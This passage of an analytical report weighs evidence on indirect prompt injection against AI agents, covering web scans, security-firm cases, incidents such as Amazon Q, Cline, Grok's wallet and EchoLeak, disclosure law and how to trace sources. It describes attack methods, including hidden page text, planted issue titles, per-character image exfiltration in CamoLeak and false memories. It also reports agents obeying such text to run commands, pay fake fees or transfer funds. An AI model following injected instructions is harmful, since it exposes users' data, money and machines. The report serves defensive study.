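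Monperrus says GPTBot, OpenAI's web crawler, carried out the instructions. But GPTBot left the name blank or sent the placeholder unchanged, which a simple program would also do if it opened every address on a page. Asking for something only a model could supply, as Monperrus did with the name, is a good way to tell a model from such a program. By that test, nothing fully followed the instructions.

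The experiment ended when an unknown person reported the hidden text to the hosting company as a violation. That person could not have known that a researcher had written it. Someone scanning the web has the same problem, so any count of attempts probably includes some tests.

### Google's scan and a percentage without a base

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It also started by searching for known phrases, but then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each match and whether the text was out of place on its page. People reviewed the results. Using a model saves reviewers a lot of reading, though Khodayari and colleagues warn that the text being checked may manipulate the model.

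Google found pranks, such as hidden requests for an AI assistant to change its tone, and attempts to make assistants recommend a business. Some website authors wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Others wanted to keep AI systems away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and several told the assistant to delete all the files on the user's machine. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little sign of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025.

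This fits what Khodayari and colleagues found, but it isn't independent confirmation. Both teams searched the same archive for similar phrases a few months apart, and most of the injections last for months, so the teams must have read many of the same pages.

Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gave no count for either month. A rise from 25 malicious pages to 33 would be a 32% increase, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten. One person could also produce it by adding eight pages to one site. A rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be much harder to dismiss, unless most of the new pages belonged to a few sites.

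Google says the monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages, but doesn't say whether it adjusted the 32% rise for differences in their size. It may well have done so. If it compared raw counts, though, a larger February snapshot could explain some or all of the rise, which Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* called a "sharp uptick". The figure is a reason to repeat the scan, but it doesn't show how common malicious injections are.

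### What security firms have seen

Security firms mostly publish individual cases, which reveal less about scale than a scan does but more about intent. The best early case comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which in December 2025 found a web page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways, that told an AI system reviewing advertisements to approve the page. The hidden text served an obvious scam, so this was almost certainly a real attempt by a hostile party. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which the trick worked on a deployed ad checker.

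Unit 42's wider report, from March 2026, describes 12 cases and rates each by what the attacker seems to want, because the team can rarely see whether an injection succeeded. A short hidden comment telling an AI system to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", even if no system that reads the page has a database.

The report also gives percentages without totals. Data destruction makes up 14.2% of the injections in Unit 42's telemetry (data its own systems collect). The nearest category in Khodayari and colleagues' study, command injection, makes up 1.0% of their cases. The two groups define categories and collect pages differently, and without Unit 42's total, readers can't tell whether 14.2% means ten pages or a thousand.

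In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani, a researcher at the security firm Forcepoint, describes ten live pages with prompt injections, found by searching for four phrases. Sewani interprets nearly all of them as serious attacks. One page asks AI systems to refuse to discuss it and to write a poem about corn instead. Sewani classifies this as denial of service. The injection Sewani considers the most technically sophisticated is in a comment labelled "AI funnies". Another page asks for a secret API key but also tells the AI system not to reveal "the flag". That is the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so the page may be a puzzle.

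Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but identifies no AI system that carried one out. Sewani also argues that identical wording on several sites points to organised tools, but people copying a popular joke would produce the same pattern. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases, but concluded that their data doesn't show coordination.

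The clearest evidence of fraud aimed at agents is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security firm Zscaler in July 2026. One site posed as documentation for a Python library. Its operator used hidden text to tell coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed them to a payment page. The operator also filled the site with search terms so that agents looking for the library would find it, and linked to ten such sites from GitHub repositories. A second operator imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to rank the fake site first.

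Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sealed test environment. Four of the models paid for the licence key. In the DeBank test, two models accepted the fake site under some conditions, but no model did when it also had the official site for comparison. Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", although no real money was at risk.

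The evidence of payments is weak. The cryptocurrency wallet on the fake documentation site had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam requested, and Zscaler suspects that the operator had used the wallet before. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the requested amount wouldn't prove that an agent had paid.

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another machine-written entry, presents Zscaler's findings as a case of "financial losses" and harm that had already occurred, but Zscaler had reported no victims. The findings are good evidence that someone attempted fraud and that some models would have fallen for it, but establishing a production incident requires evidence that a deployed agent paid.

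Adding up the firms' cases would count some sites twice. Unit 42 and Sewani both list a site with instructions for AI systems to send $5,000 through PayPal, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the same site selling running shoes. Unit 42's example about printing "cabbage" five million times also appears in Khodayari and colleagues' collection.

### What criminals offer for sale

Criminal forums can give earlier warning than scans of the web, because sellers may advertise a tool before anyone uses it. *Notes from Underground*, published by the email security firm Proofpoint in July 2026, describes tools that generate injections for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions to the tools start at about $150 a month.

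The calendar tool is the most worrying of these. It hides instructions in the agenda of a meeting invitation, telling the recipient's assistant to upload financial data and then delete the instructions. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it, so an assistant asked to summarise the week's meetings might read it without any mistake by the user. The PDF tool looks less capable. One of its files contains an instruction to "send all XLSX files" to an email address, but Proofpoint admits that an assistant may never process that part of the file.

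Criminals' advertisements are often false. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that many of the claims about AI on criminal forums have not been validated, and that some criminals doubt them. According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), a growing number of sellers offer no demonstration, and many supposedly new criminal language models only pass a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI's service.

Proofpoint's evidence is better than an advertisement alone because it includes files and messages the tools produced. The tools therefore exist, and their sellers expect customers. Proofpoint doesn't report how many people have bought them or whether the output has worked against a real assistant. It calls the methods experimental and hasn't seen attackers use injected emails regularly or on a large scale. It says most criminals have little reason to change because tricking people still works well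 enough. Proofpoint sells protection against these attacks, so its admission that they are still uncommon deserves more weight than its prediction that they will soon spread.

### What scans miss

A search for known attack phrases can miss attacks that are worded differently. One of Monperrus's three prompts stated that agents should query a certain address to get the author's full profile. In Zscaler's example, fake documentation presented the payment as a routine step in fixing an error. A list of typical attack phrases could easily miss both, because neither needed to tell the model to ignore anything. Careful attackers have good reason to avoid the best-known wording, so the low sophistication that Google reports may partly result from the search method.

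Researchers can't easily measure how many injections their searches miss. They could read a random sample of pages in full, but at 8 affected pages per million, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no injection of the kind the search already finds. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound. Their search phrases were in English, and their method couldn't read text inside images. A site operator can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve a clean page to Common Crawl. Other pages assemble the text after they load, as the fake advertisement for glasses did with some of its hidden instructions, so a search of the stored page may miss it.

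Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google has seen injections there and plans a separate study. Outside researchers cannot see company documents, chat messages or support tickets, although these are where an assistant is most likely to have access to valuable data.

Email is the most serious gap, because an attacker can send a message directly to a particular company's assistant instead of putting text on a web page and hoping that the right agent visits. The rate of 8 pages per million doesn't measure how often that happens. Email providers and security firms that filter mail could run a similar search on the messages they handle, but when Barracuda found hidden instructions in phishing emails in October 2026, it didn't report how many messages it had checked or how many contained them.

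## Reading reports of incidents in deployed products

Scans of the web can find hostile instructions but rarely show whether an AI system followed them or whether anyone lost anything, so analysts turn to reports of incidents in deployed products. Vendors, victims, journalists and the people who find flaws write these reports, and use words such as "attack" and "hijacked" for anything from a laboratory test to a theft.

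### Three questions for sorting reports

Readers can sort most reports by asking who planted the text, whether a deployed system followed its instructions, and whether anyone lost something as a result.

| Level | Who planted the text | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A researcher or other tester | The attack worked on a real product |
| Attempt | Anyone else | The text was somewhere an AI system might read it |
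| Confirmed compromise | Anyone else | A deployed system did what the text told it to do |
| Confirmed harm | Anyone else | Someone lost money, data or control of a machine because the system obeyed |

The last two levels both cover production incidents. "Confirmed" means the evidence comes from someone who could see the relevant records, or from records that anyone can check. If the evidence is enough to answer one question but not the next, the case stays at the lower level until more evidence appears.

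The levels apply to the injection, not to the whole event. A company may have proof of a theft but only suspect that injection played a part in it. It helps to ask whether the loss would have happened without the injection.

### The July 2026 demonstrations

In July 2026, four research teams "broke AI agents four ways in ten days", according to the headline of Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*. All four results came from researchers, so they are at most demonstrations, even if the flaws are serious.

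In the first, the firm Manifold Security attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, and starts one when the user clicks. It never checks that the click is real, so another browser extension can fake one with six lines of code. By default the user still has to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode the assistant reads the mail silently.

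The attack works only if the victim has already installed a rogue extension that can run code on Anthropic's site, as noted in *Prompt Injection*, The Hacker News' page of news summaries. According to IT-Branschen, Anthropic confirmed the report and had already logged the forged-click problem. But Manifold found that the attack still worked in the version released on 7 July.

This attack isn't prompt injection as defined here, because the rogue extension supplies no text for the model to follow. It can only choose from Anthropic's own list of tasks, a limit Anthropic had imposed in May after an earlier flaw let other extensions send the assistant any prompt.

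A second July result, agent data injection, is harder to classify. Attackers edit text that is open to outsiders, adding punctuation that an agent's software uses to structure data, such as the braces in a JSON file. Forkast explains that the model then treats the attacker's text as trusted details, such as a sender's name or a button's identifier. In one demonstration, an agent asked to summarise reviews clicked "Buy Now" because of a planted product review. The agent was still working on the user's task, but with false information about the page. An analyst could include or exclude such cases, but should state which.

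MemGhost, also from July, clearly fits the definition. A single email gets an assistant to save a false claim about its user and hide the change. The claim then influences the assistant's answers in later sessions. The user sees only an ordinary reply, so if a criminal did the same thing, the victim would probably have nothing to report.

### Amazon Q: a hostile prompt inside the product

In July 2025 a hacker got a destructive prompt into a public release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant that runs inside the editor VS Code. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the incident. The prompt told an AI agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and to delete the user's cloud resources.

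AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, explains how the prompt got into the extension. One of Amazon's build tools had a GitHub token (a key that lets software act on a code repository) with broader access than it should have had. The hacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. AWS then revoked the token, removed the code and released a clean version.

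AWS changed its account within two days. In a copy of the original 23 July bulletin, AWS described an attempted "potentially unapproved code modification" and said it "did not affect any production services or end-users". In the version updated on 25 July, AWS acknowledged that Amazon had distributed the malicious code to users, but said a syntax error stopped it from running. Anyone who copied the first version would have recorded that the code never reached customers.

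The hacker gave a different reason for the failure, claiming to have planted "a wiper designed to be defective" to see whether Amazon would own up, according to SC Media. The case is classed as an attempt either way, because someone outside Amazon planted the text and no deployed system is known to have obeyed it.

AWS based its conclusion on inspecting the code. Its bulletin doesn't give the number of people who installed version 1.84.0 or mention any check of customers' machines. These omissions matter less than they would for an ordinary injection, because the code is public and others can look for the error.

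It is also doubtful that this was prompt injection, and the case is better described as a software supply-chain attack with a hostile prompt as its payload. The hacker got in through a badly configured token and left behind a prompt, which reached users as part of the product's own code rather than in a document or message that the assistant was reading for someone. A defence that perfectly separated instructions from data would not have stopped it.

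### Cline: a proven release and a probable injection

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. The vendor's *Post-mortem* (Cline, 2026) and *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), written by the researcher who found the underlying flaw, together give an unusually full record of the incident.

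On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up Anthropic's Claude to sort the bug reports, called issues, that people post on the project's GitHub page. The software copied the title of each new issue into Claude's prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and Claude could run commands, so a title containing an instruction to install a certain package could make Claude run an attacker's code.

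The job that ran Claude couldn't access the keys for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with a nightly job that could. An attacker could fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk so that GitHub would delete the legitimate files, then replace them with poisoned ones. The nightly job would load the poisoned files and expose the keys.

The researcher, Adnan Khan, reported all this on 1 January and followed up three times without getting a useful reply. He published the flaw on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the vulnerable jobs and began replacing its keys. But its staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

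The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working keys. Khan told Cline, which answered that it had revoked every old token. But one still worked, and six days later someone used it to publish version 2.3.0, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. Cline replaced the version after about eight hours.

The unauthorised release is certain, but the evidence that it began with prompt injection is circumstantial. Khan had tested the injection only on a private copy of the project, where Claude followed the injected instructions every time. In the real project's logs, Khan noticed suspicious failures of the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind that a public cache-poisoning tool can leave behind. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline built from public archives, adds that an account called "glthub-actions", with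 an "l" in place of the first "i", opened and closed a series of test issues on 31 January.

Injection is the most likely explanation. Khan calls the issue-sorting job "the most obvious path" but also writes that the intruder's first step is unclear. Cline describes how an attacker *could* have obtained the token but doesn't state that this intruder used that method, and its post-mortem contains no log of Claude following the intruder's text. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) leaves out this uncertainty, stating that "an unknown actor exploited the same flaw".

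The harm is confirmed but fairly small. Cline found that the program's own code was unchanged and that nobody had accessed user data, and it describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project that poses no security risk. Still, installing an agent with full system access on someone's computer without their consent is a loss of control over that machine. The number of people affected is less certain. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post that reports about 4,000 downloads, some of which may have come from automated systems.

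This evidence confirms that a harmful version of Cline was released, and prompt injection in production probably started the attack. If it did, the release could still have been prevented if Claude had been unable to run commands, if the two jobs had not shared a cache, or if Cline had deleted the right token.

### Grok and Bankr: a public theft with no surviving prompt

In May 2026 an attacker took cryptocurrency worth about $174,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The wallet came from Bankr, a trading service that creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it and carries out the orders the account posts.

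Most of the reports agree on how the theft worked. The wallet held a membership token that gave it wider permission to transfer funds. The attacker posted a message to Grok, Grok replied with a transfer order, and Bankr sent three billion units of the currency DRB to the attacker, who quickly sold them. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes the company as saying, "A prompt-injection exploit got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr."

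This incident caused confirmed harm. A company with access to the records named injection as the cause, and the transfer is on a public blockchain. The incident is stronger evidence of a successful injection than the Cline case, although much less information about it is public.

The main gap is the prompt, which the attacker deleted before anyone captured it, according to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*. The well-known detail that it was in Morse code comes from posts written around the time, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. The two outlets also disagree about whether the attacker sent the membership token to the wallet, as Live Bitcoin News suggests, or found it already there, as CryptoSlate writes.

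Without the prompt, it is hard to divide the blame between Grok and Bankr. If the attacker asked Grok to translate Morse code and Grok did so, Grok performed an ordinary task, and the more serious failure was that Bankr treated the translation as a payment order. If the message persuaded Grok to order a transfer itself, Grok failed too. Bankr pointed to Grok in its statement, but it had a commercial reason to draw attention away from its own rules about who could move money.

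Either way, the injection was the immediate cause, because nobody would have ordered the transfer without it. The injection could empty the wallet only because a chatbot's public reply was enough to authorise a payment.

### The second half of 2026

Reports from the second half of the year are more numerous, but most describe demonstrations. The Hacker News' page on prompt injection has 20 summaries dated from July to September 2026, and none describes a confirmed compromise by a hostile party. In July, for example, the firm Noma Security showed that a public issue could make an AI agent on GitHub copy an organisation's private files into a public comment. The weakness is similar to Cline's, but in this case researchers exploited it.

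Some of the summaries say nobody has exploited the flaw in practice, but those statements vary in strength. The firm Varonis found no evidence that attackers had used CoSnitch, a set of flaws in Microsoft's consumer Copilot that could leak data after a single click. But Varonis doesn't hold Microsoft's logs, which would be the best place to look for such evidence.

The best-documented hostile activity from these months consists of attempts. For example, Zscaler reported fake documentation sites that asked coding agents to pay $3 for a licence key. The firm Rescana later described this as active exploitation with "confirmed cryptocurrency payments", but Zscaler had found no proof that any agent outside its own tests paid, so the case remains an attempt.

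Some commercial websites have an "Ask AI" button that opens the visitor's chatbot with a prewritten prompt, and a few of these prompts tell the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft had identified 31 companies doing this by February 2026, with more than 50 different prompts. Some chatbots probably obeyed, but to confirm a compromise, an investigator would have to find the planted preference in a real user's saved memory.

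### Why so few cases become public in full

Many victims never learn that they were attacked. Someone whose assistant has saved a false memory or a planted preference gets slightly worse advice and has no reason to investigate. Even a theft may look like normal activity, because the agent uses its owner's account and permissions.

An investigator who suspects injection may not be able to prove it. Ordinary logs can show that an assistant sent an email or opened an address but omit the text the model had just read. Companies have good reasons to delete that text, because storing it costs money and creates a second copy of customers' private documents. At Cline, Claude worked in a temporary environment that GitHub discards after each job. In the Grok case, the best copy of the evidence was a post that the attacker could delete.

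The official cause of an incident may also leave out the injection. Cline's advisory about the unauthorised release begins with a "compromised npm publish token", which is accurate, but anyone counting incidents by that description would classify this one as credential theft. The same will probably happen whenever an attacker uses injection to get a password or key and then does the damage with it.

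Lawyers may advise a company to say little as long as customers could sue or a regulator might investigate. Business customers may not want a supplier to reveal that they were victims. Attackers have no reason to explain a method that still works. Those who do talk, like the Amazon Q hacker, may make their motives sound better than they were.

There is a good case for withholding some details, because developers usually can't fix an injection as completely as an ordinary bug, and a published attack text may remain useful to criminals. The researcher Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot alter the figures in a report and copy the instructions into the new file. Microsoft first blocked the original wording and later upgraded the model. Måløy reported that a reworded version worked the day after the upgrade, and he published the technique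 144 days after first reporting it.

The Cline case shows that keeping a flaw private can do harm. Khan kept the flaw private for 39 days, during which Cline did nothing and someone else apparently found it. Cline acted within half an hour of publication. Secrecy also means that other companies can't check whether they have the same weakness, and that guesses such as the Morse code story become accepted as fact.

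A vendor can describe an incident in detail without publishing a working attack. It can release the timeline, the agent's permissions, the actions the agent took and a description of which logs the vendor searched, and withhold the exact wording of the injection until it has fixed the flaw. Cline's post-mortem comes close to this, but it doesn't state whether anyone found a record of the injection itself.

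### Collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database collects public reports about harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event into one numbered entry. *Incident 1680*, the entry on Cline, names its editor and lists five reports, including Khan's account and two responses from Cline. The description uses "reportedly" for the claim that an unknown actor exploited prompt injection, which is the right level of confidence.

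The editors depend on what others have published, so this careful wording doesn't mean that they investigated the event themselves, and a case that nobody reports is unlikely to appear. For the Grok theft, the AI Incident Database lists sources that include an entertainment site and a company that tests AI systems, and both repeat the Morse code detail.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies much more on automation. Software classifies news stories and writes summaries, and each entry carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The monitor correctly labels *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) as realised harm. It gives the same label to *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), which reports that harm had "already occurred", although the news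 was only that OpenAI had found and patched weaknesses in its browser agent.

The summaries can also get the facts wrong. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) says "safeguards" prevented damage, whereas AWS says a syntax error did. A reader of the OECD entry might conclude that Amazon's defences had worked.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, includes case studies that break each attack into steps and match every step to a named technique. Outsiders can propose cases, and MITRE's staff decide what to include. The case studies cover both researchers' exercises and real incidents, and each is labelled as one or the other. ATLAS is more useful for learning how attacks work than for estimating how often they happen.

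A current count of prompt injections is hard to get from any of these three sources. The AI Incident Database's entry on Cline lists the parties and products involved but has no label for the type of attack, so a count would require searching the text and reading each result. The OECD's labels need the same checking. A count from ATLAS would have to exclude the researchers' exercises.

### Who has to report an incident

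Most reporting duties depend on what was lost, not on how the attacker did it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the UK's equivalent, an organisation must report a breach of personal data to its national regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If an assistant emailed customer records to a stranger, the organisation would normally have to report it. But the report doesn't have to include the model's input, and the regulator doesn't have to publish it.

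The Amazon Q, Cline and Grok incidents probably wouldn't have triggered this duty. The prompt planted in Amazon Q never ran, Cline found that no user data had been accessed, and the attacker in the Grok case took currency, not personal information.

The rule does sometimes bring AI cases to light. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency revealed a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) and *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) both describe the case. It doesn't belong in a count of prompt injections, because the agent was the attacker's tool, not a victim's assistant that had followed injected instructions.

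The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is better suited to attacks on software products. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. Severe incidents include those that could lead to malicious code running on a user's system, so a release like Amazon Q's would probably qualify today. It is less clear whether Cline's would, because the company maintains that the added program wasn't malicious.

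These warnings go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. The act also leaves out many services that run entirely in the cloud. Some of their providers must report significant incidents under a separate EU law, the NIS2 directive.

The EU AI Act's rules on serious incidents cover high-risk AI systems and the most capable general-purpose models. An incident counts as serious only if it involves harm such as death, serious damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights. Most email and coding assistants aren't classed as high-risk, and a single $174,000 theft probably wouldn't count as serious.

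In the US, the main reporting duties also depend on an incident's consequences. State laws require companies to tell people when certain kinds of their personal information leak. Listed companies must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. An injection that exposed a few hundred mailboxes could fall well below that threshold at a large company. California also requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these in terms of catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model, so the requirement wouldn't cover an ordinary theft through an email assistant.

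## Tracing a claim to its first source and counting it once

Few prompt injection cases become public in detail, but writers repeatedly retell the ones that do. The person who found the flaw publishes a post, the vendor issues a record, news sites summarise both, and a review article cites the news sites. Details change along the way, and an analyst who counts documents instead of events will count the best-known cases several times.

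Tracing a claim takes five steps:

1. Write down the exact claim, including what any number in it measures.
2. Follow the citations back to the earliest document that makes the claim.
3. Read that document and compare its wording with later versions.
4. Note who had direct knowledge, and of which facts.
5. Put every document about the same event under one entry, and count the entry once.

The fourth step usually identifies more than one person. Whoever found a flaw knows how the attack worked, while the vendor knows what it fixed and what its logs show. A journalist may add something new by interviewing them, but not by summarising another site.

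The first source can also be wrong, as Amazon's first bulletin about Amazon Q was, so it is worth checking whether the source has changed since others quoted it.

### A score attached to the wrong flaw

*Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models and AI Agent Systems* (Gulyamov, Gulyamov and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed article in *Information*, reviews research and incidents from 2023 to 2025. Its abstract gives a severity score of 9.6 ("critical") to CVE-2025-53773, the flaw that let attackers take over a developer's computer by planting text for GitHub Copilot to read. Microsoft's official record gives the flaw a score of 7.8 ("high").

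The review's introduction, Copilot section and conclusion attribute the 9.6 score to CamoLeak, a different flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat. Someone probably attached the score to the wrong Copilot flaw when writing the abstract.

The researcher Omer Mayraz discovered CamoLeak in June 2025. Copilot Chat followed instructions hidden in the description of a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), and those instructions could tell it to search the victim's private code for passwords and keys. Getting the secrets out was harder because GitHub routes outside images through its own proxy, Camo, and the browser loads only links that Camo has signed. Mayraz therefore prepared a signed link for every character, each leading to an invisible one-pixel image on an outside server. Copilot then spelled out the secret as a series of these images, and the server recorded which ones the victim's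 browser requested and in what order. GitHub responded by turning off images in Copilot Chat on 14 August 2025.

It is unclear who gave CamoLeak its score of 9.6. Gulyamov and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Legit Security and four news stories, but they don't name a scorer, and they give no CVE number where they describe the flaw. The 7.8 is Microsoft's rating, published in a public record. Until the source of the 9.6 is known, the two scores shouldn't appear side by side as if the same organisation had rated both flaws.

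The wrong score of 9.6 for CVE-2025-53773 also appears in *Prompt injection explained*, a page by the security firm Vectra AI, and on the website SoftwareSeni. Either may have copied it from the review, from the other or from some other page. All three sources give 9.6, but none of them scored the flaw, and the organisation that did gave it a 7.8.

### Forty-five "primary sources"

Gulyamov and colleagues say they identified 45 primary sources, which is also the number of entries in their reference list. A primary source normally comes from someone who did or saw what it describes. Judging by their types, not all of the references seem to meet that definition.

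| Type of source | References | About the two Copilot flaws |
|---|---|---|
| News sites | 11 | 6 |
| Preprints | 10 | 0 |
| Journal and conference papers | 7 | 0 |
| Company blogs | 6 | 1 |
| Personal blogs | 5 | 2 |
| OWASP pages | 2 | 0 |
| AI companies' own pages | 2 | 0 |
| Databases and code pages | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 9 |

Nine of the 45 references describe the same two flaws, four for CVE-2025-53773 and five for CamoLeak, and most of the nine are news stories. The list omits Microsoft's record, which would have shown that the score was wrong. Citing blogs is not a problem in itself. The person who found CVE-2025-53773 wrote about it on a personal blog, and that post is a better source for how the attack worked than a journal article would be.

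Judging by their titles, only two of the seven journal and conference papers on the list are about attacking language models or detecting such attacks. Two others, on contracts in cyberspace and on "cyber addictions", are by members of the review's own team.

An earlier preprint, *Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models and AI Agent Systems* (2025), made larger claims. Its abstract mentions "over 120" papers and reports and its method section mentions 142 primary sources, but it lists only 38 references, two of which link to the same web page. The published version corrects most of this, although a note under one table still gives the number of sources as 35. The published conclusion also drops a statement that attackers had moved on to "weaponized exploits deployable at scale". Review and revision improved the paper but left the 9.6 in the abstract.

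One revision made a claim harder to check. In July 2025, news sites reported that a researcher had got ChatGPT to reveal Windows product keys by presenting the request as a guessing game. The preprint cited four news stories about it. The published version keeps the sentences but replaces two of the stories with academic papers on jailbreaking from 2023 and 2024. Readers who follow the new citations won't find the event, because the papers were written before it happened. News stories are the better source for an event in the news.

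The most serious change of wording concerns an attack described on a personal blog, in which hidden text in a PDF got Claude to switch on a pump through industrial control software. The blog post's title, as given in the reference list, includes the words "Attack Demonstration". Gulyamov and colleagues also use "demonstration" in places, but elsewhere they call the attack an "incident" and a "compromise" that damaged equipment, and they include it among their "real-world exploits". Someone compiling a list of physical damage caused by prompt injection could easily copy it as a production incident. To avoid that mistake, they would need to check the blog to find out whether the pump was real.

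The review is still useful. Its account of how the Copilot attack worked matches the finder's, and it correctly names the version of Visual Studio that fixed the flaw. Gulyamov and colleagues also acknowledge that most documented exploits come from controlled demonstrations, and that nobody outside the industry knows how often attacks happen in deployed products. They call for companies to share anonymised incident data, and point out that two vendors that advertise "robustness against prompt injection" may have run very different tests. The review is a good source for these arguments, but its numbers and case descriptions are best checked elsewhere.

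### EchoLeak: one flaw, many documents

Double counting can happen even when every document is accurate. Aim Security reported EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider's email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has a vulnerability record for it (CVE-2025-32711), and an academic case study analyses it. An analyst who lists security firms' findings, vulnerability records and research papers separately, then adds up the lists, will count this one flaw three times.

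Readers can just as easily mistake the three documents for independent confirmation. Aim Security knew about the attack firsthand, while Microsoft knew about the repair firsthand and was best placed to look for victims. The case study helps explain the flaw but doesn't show that anyone found a second flaw.

Retellings of EchoLeak can make it look like two attacks. Vectra AI describes a crafted email that sent data out without the user doing anything. Prem AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025* describes a presentation called "Q3 Strategy Update" with instructions hidden in the speaker notes. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot showed them their own recent emails instead. Both pages use the name EchoLeak, the same CVE number and the same score of 9.3. The CVE number shows that they are meant to describe one flaw, but someone sorting cases by description would record one attack by email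 and another by shared document. The entry should follow the email account, which agrees with the case study, and note that Prem AI's version differs for unknown reasons.

Microsoft reported that it knew of no exploitation of the flaw against customers. Vectra AI nevertheless lists the flaw among those that "demonstrate active production exploitation". It writes that such CVE records prove attackers are targeting production systems, but a CVE record proves only that a product had a flaw.

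The same applies to reassuring evidence. Microsoft's statement, CISA's entry of "none" for exploitation and the case study's timeline all indicate that nobody used EchoLeak against real victims. But Microsoft holds the logs of its own service, so the other two probably rely on what Microsoft found, and all three should count as one observation.

Duplicates distort proportions as well as totals, because people write more documents about famous cases. Suppose an analyst finds ten flaws. One involves email and has nine documents about it, while the other nine involve coding tools and have one document each. Email accounts for half of the 18 documents but only a tenth of the flaws, so counting documents would make email look five times as common as it is among these flaws.

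A shared CVE number is the easiest way to recognise duplicates. Without one, the analyst can compare the product, the dates, the finder's name and any unusual details of the method. If it is still unclear whether two reports describe the same event, the total should be given as a range. For example, 12 entries with one uncertain pair make 11 or 12 cases.

A reviewer can also merge too much. Adnan Khan's test on a private copy of Cline's project and the later unauthorised release of Cline probably involved the same flaw, but only the release affected real users. The test and the release need separate, linked entries, so that a count of flaws includes one case and a count of production incidents includes only the release, marked as probably caused by injection.

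The merged entry should keep Khan's account, Cline's post-mortem and the timeline built from public archives, because each contains facts that the others lack. It should also record which document supports which fact, so that a later correction to one document doesn't cast doubt on the rest of the entry.

### How a scan became a hijacking

Google's scan of the web, published in April 2026, found pranks, attempts at promotion and a few attempts to steal data. AI News (2026) covered the scan, claimed in its headline that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", and attributed the warning to Google's researchers.

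Google had searched stored copies of web pages, so it could find planted instructions but not agents that obeyed them. The headline therefore presents attempts as confirmed compromises.

The article contains nothing to support the change. Its only example is a hypothetical one, introduced with the word "picture", in which a personnel department's agent reads a job candidate's website and then emails the staff directory to an outsider. The article names no company where this happened, quotes nobody at Google and gives no figures from the scan. Its advice, such as denying write access to an agent that only does research, is sensible but doesn't depend on the inaccurate headline. The article is also right that a hijacked agent's actions may look like normal work, which might make victims hard to find but isn't evidence that there were any.

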